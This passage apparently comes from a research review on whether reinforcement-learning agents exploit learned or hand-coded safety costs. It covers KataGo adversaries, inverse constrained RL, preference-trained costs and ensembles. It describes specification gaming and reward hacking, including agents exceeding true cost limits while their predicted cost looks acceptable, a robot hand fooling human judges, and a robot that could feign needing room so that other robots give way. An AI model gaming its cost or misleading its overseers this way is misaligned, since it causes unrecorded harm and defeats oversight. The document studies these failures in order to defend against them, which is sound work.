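Their first adversary tricked KataGo, playing without search, into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. The researchers responded with a hand-coded rule that stopped KataGo from passing until passing could no longer change the result. The new version was about as strong as the old one, and the trick never worked against it. But they then trained another adversary that exploited a different weakness, luring KataGo into losing a large ring of stones. Against the protected version, it won all 1,048 games when KataGo played without search and 95.7% when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move.

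*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested whether retraining would do better. KataGo's developer had added positions from the ring attack to its training, and the original adversary then never won. But after further training that used only 8% of the compute spent on the defence, the adversary won 92% of games with a slight variation of its strategy.

Tseng and colleagues then trained KataGo and an adversary against each other for nine rounds. Afterwards, KataGo lost only a few per cent of games to the earlier adversaries, but a new adversary trained with less than 5% of KataGo's training compute beat it in 81% of games. KataGo was harder to beat when it searched further. Replacing the type of neural network didn't remove the weakness either. Most of the successful attacks still used a ring of stones, and people found the variations no harder to defend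 against than the original.

The rule completely blocked one exploit but none of the others. Retraining protected KataGo well against attacks it had seen, but poorly against slight variations of them. These adversaries were trying to win at Go, as their designers intended, so this isn't specification gaming. But agents that benefit from errors in a learned cost have a similar incentive to search for them. Those agents may also be harder to stop than the Go adversaries, because the rules of Go give the true result of every game, while harm often goes unrecorded.

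### Learning a cost from demonstrations

If a designer can't describe a constraint but can show an expert obeying it, inverse constrained reinforcement learning can infer a cost from the expert's behaviour. Anwar and colleagues illustrate this with two bridges. The agent's reward favours the lower bridge because it is closer to the goal, but the expert takes the upper one because the lower bridge is occupied by a lion that the simulator doesn't include. Since the expert gives up reward by taking the longer route, there must be a reason to avoid the shorter one.

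Their method starts with an untrained cost model and repeats two steps:

1. Train an agent to earn reward while keeping the current predicted cost low.
2. Adjust the model to lower the cost of what the expert does and raise the cost of what the agent does.

The adjustments to the cost cancel out where the agent and the expert behave alike. When the agent takes a shortcut that the expert avoids, the cost of that shortcut rises, and the agent has to find another way in the next round. The method thus retrains the cost on the agent's own exploits, and Anwar and colleagues report that it can also prevent reward hacking.

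The method requires a known reward, an expert who obeys the rules and nearly maximises that reward, and a simulator where the agent can break rules without causing harm. The paper also reports that a learned cost can work for agents with a different body or reward. A new reward could still be risky because it might lead agents to places the first agent never visited, where the learned cost has not been corrected.

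Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, learn constraints from expert demonstrations without having the agent try unsafe actions. They first learn how the environment responds to actions, then generate small changes to the expert's behaviour that would have earned more reward. The method assumes the expert is good enough that only a constraint can explain why it didn't make those changes, so it treats them as violations. They report safer behaviour than earlier methods that learn from fixed data. But if a driver simply overlooked a faster lane, the method would wrongly learn that the lane is forbidden.

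Researchers usually measure the true cost separately. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), for example, scores each method by how often the trained agent breaks the real constraint and how much reward it collects before doing so.

A few methods involve several agents. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes one in which a team recovers the constraints of a group of experts in a constrained Markov game. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) notes that existing methods typically assume experts have identical objectives, and proposes a way to separate shared constraints from personal preferences. In *Inverse Safety Filtering* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026), robots infer each other's constraints by watching how safety filters change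 their actions.

These multi-agent methods are designed to recover constraints, not to resist agents that look for errors in them. In principle, a robot could exploit the last method by moving as if it needed more room than it does, so that the other robots give way.

### Learning a cost from comparisons

People can often judge which of two episodes is safer even if they can't demonstrate safe behaviour. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, show why a cost that predicts such judgements can still fail as a constraint. The usual approach, the Bradley–Terry model, turns a difference in cost into a probability:

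P(episode 1 is preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(C₁ − C₂))

C₁ and C₂ are the predicted costs of the two episodes. Training on comparisons teaches the model to rank episodes correctly, but whether the average cost exceeds a limit depends on the size of each cost. Suppose nine episodes cost 10 each and a disastrous tenth costs 150, so the average is 24 and exceeds a limit of 20. A model that predicts 10 for each of the nine and 60 for the disaster ranks all ten correctly, but the average predicted cost is 15, which is within the limit.

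Li and colleagues' version also uses labels that mark each episode as safe or unsafe. It requires the predicted cost of an unsafe episode to exceed the limit by a margin, which they call a dead zone, and this pushes up the predictions for the worst episodes. They compared it with two earlier preference methods and with an agent trained on the simulator's own cost. The table gives the true cost per episode in three robot navigation tasks:

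| Cost used in training | Goal (limit 20) | Push (limit 35) | Button (limit 40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator's own cost | 20.70 | 36.17 | 38.25 |
| Standard preference model | 26.97 | 41.85 | 50.78 |
| Preference model with a dead zone | 18.50 | 34.86 | 37.51 |
| Earlier method with a yes-or-no cost | 8.20 | 20.05 | 4.26 |

Every agent appeared to satisfy the constraint it was trained on. The standard preference model's agents had an acceptable predicted cost but an excessive true cost, and in the Goal task they earned slightly more reward than the agent trained on the simulator's cost. This meets the definition of specification gaming, although the agents may not have searched for a loophole, because the model had made the whole limit too loose. The yes-or-no method made the limit too strict, so its agents were safe but earned only about a quarter as much reward in the Goal task.

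In the Goal and Push tasks, a margin of 0.1 was too small to fix the problem, 1 worked well, and 2 made the agents too cautious. Li and colleagues are also optimistic in assuming that people's judgements contain no mistakes, as the robot hand example shows.

### Writing a cost from a description

Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, use a language model to write a cost function from a description of the danger. Their method, PROCO, is for agents that must learn from recorded data containing no violations. They instruct the language model to be cautious and to count states near a danger as unsafe too. PROCO then uses a learned model of the environment to simulate where the recorded situations might lead, and penalises those that would soon become unsafe.

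The training data were safe, but the researchers also used 100 unsafe examples per task to check the cost functions. They asked the language model to revise any function that missed an unsafe example or flagged too many safe states. Results were poor without these checks or without the instruction to be cautious, so the first draft of a cost was not reliable enough.

Adding PROCO to an existing method called FISOR raised the number of simulated robot tasks in which agents were safe from 0 to 15 out of 17. The simulator measured violations separately from the generated cost. Average reward fell from 0.50 to 0.14, where 1 is the highest in the recorded data, which means much of the safety gain came from the agents doing less. On another task, PROCO performed about as well as a version of FISOR trained with many real violations.

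In PROCO, a model writes the cost as a formula that an engineer could read. The cost could therefore combine the convenience of a learned cost with the openness of a hand-coded one. It could also share the weakness of a hand-coded cost, because the formula may omit a danger that appears in neither the description nor the 100 examples.

### What a fair comparison would need

Comparisons with a simulator's own cost don't show whether learned costs are harder to exploit than the hand-coded costs designers use in practice. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the hand-coded cost was also the true cost, so there was no gap between the two for agents to exploit. The same is true of the tests of SMALL, the closest comparison with several agents. Shmueli and Shperberg likewise checked CA-MAMBA's predictions against the environment's own cost. Designers need a learned cost only when they lack a perfect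 rule, but these experiments measure how much is lost by replacing a perfect rule with a learned model.

An experiment to settle this question would need a true cost hidden from the people building either kind of cost. For example, a simulator of a warehouse with ten robots could calculate injuries to people from the forces on their bodies. One group of engineers would write a cost based on the robots' sensor readings. Another group would train a model to predict the cost from the same readings, using clips that people had labelled. Both groups would have the same budget, say 40 hours of work.

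Each group should produce several costs, because comparing one careful rule with one poor model would prove little. The learned and hand-coded costs should be about equally accurate on ordinary behaviour before training begins. The environment has to be complex enough that nobody can list every exploit, unlike the cleaning gridworld, where the designer could.

The researchers would then train identical teams against each cost for, say, 1 million, 10 million and 100 million steps. They should use the same algorithm throughout, because Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling produce very different KL divergences for a similar amount of optimisation, so equal divergence doesn't mean equal pressure. Two more teams would help distinguish exploitation from incompetence. One would train on the hidden true cost, to show what the algorithm can achieve, and the other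 would train without a penalty.

The main result would be two curves for each kind of cost, showing the recorded cost and the true cost. If the recorded cost stays below its limit while the true cost rises, the agents are exploiting the recorded cost. The true-cost curves for hand-coded and learned costs might cross. Teams trained on hand-coded costs might soon find a gap left by a missing sensor and cause two injuries per episode at every later stage, while teams trained on learned costs go from 0.5 injuries per episode to 1 and then 4. Which kind is harder to exploit would then depend on how long the agents train. Repeating the experiment with one, two and ten robots would show whether learned costs get worse faster as the number of possible arrangements grows.

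In a second stage, both groups would have the same number of hours to repair their costs, and new teams would then train against the repaired costs. Testing the repairs only on the old exploits would be misleading, as it was for KataGo. The researchers should also measure total harm, not just the number of exploits. Agents gamed the learned tax planner, but it still produced higher welfare than the formula, so the cost that agents exploit more often could be the safer choice.

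### Combining rules, models and retraining

A designer doesn't have to choose only one kind of cost. The simplest combination takes the higher of the two:

cost = max(hand-coded cost, learned cost)

An agent can then exploit only the violations that both the rule and the model miss. If each misses 10% of violations and their errors are unrelated, only 1% go undetected. Taking the average would protect less, because a model that wrongly predicts zero would halve the rule's penalty. But taking the maximum also adds up their false alarms. If the rule and the model each flag 5% of safe actions, together they may flag almost 10%, and PROCO shows how much reward an agent can lose by being cautious.

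To prevent the worst outcomes, a designer can forbid an action instead of penalizing it, as the rule against early passing did in KataGo. Such a rule holds however much the agents would gain by breaking it, but it covers only the actions that someone has thought to forbid.

Designers can also train several cost models (an ensemble) and use the highest prediction. This works if the models make different mistakes. If five models each have a 20% chance of missing a danger and their errors are independent, the chance that all five miss it is 0.03%. That chance could be close to 20% if the models learned from the same clips and none of the clips shows the danger. Aouad and colleagues cite several studies in which such ensembles, or deliberately pessimistic estimates, reduced overoptimisation. One of these, *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023), found that ensembles reduced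 reward hacking but did not eliminate it, because the models often made the same errors.

Retraining during optimisation has clearer benefits. In Li and colleagues' Goal task, the true cost was 22.70 when the preference model learned only from data collected beforehand, and 18.50 when it also learned from new judgements of the agent's behaviour. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit with their formula for reinforcement learning. If k successive reward models each guide an equal part of the optimisation, the gain in gold score rises by

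β × d × log k

With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.3, a single model has lost all its benefit by d = 28. Replacing it once, at d = 14, leaves a gain of about 5.8. This estimate is untested and assumes that each new model is as good as the first was at the start.

Retraining also depends on someone recognising the exploit. If the people who judged the robot hand had watched more clips from the same camera, they would have approved the trick again, and the retrained model would have learned to reward it. They would have needed a second camera or a touch sensor to tell that the hand wasn't holding the ball.
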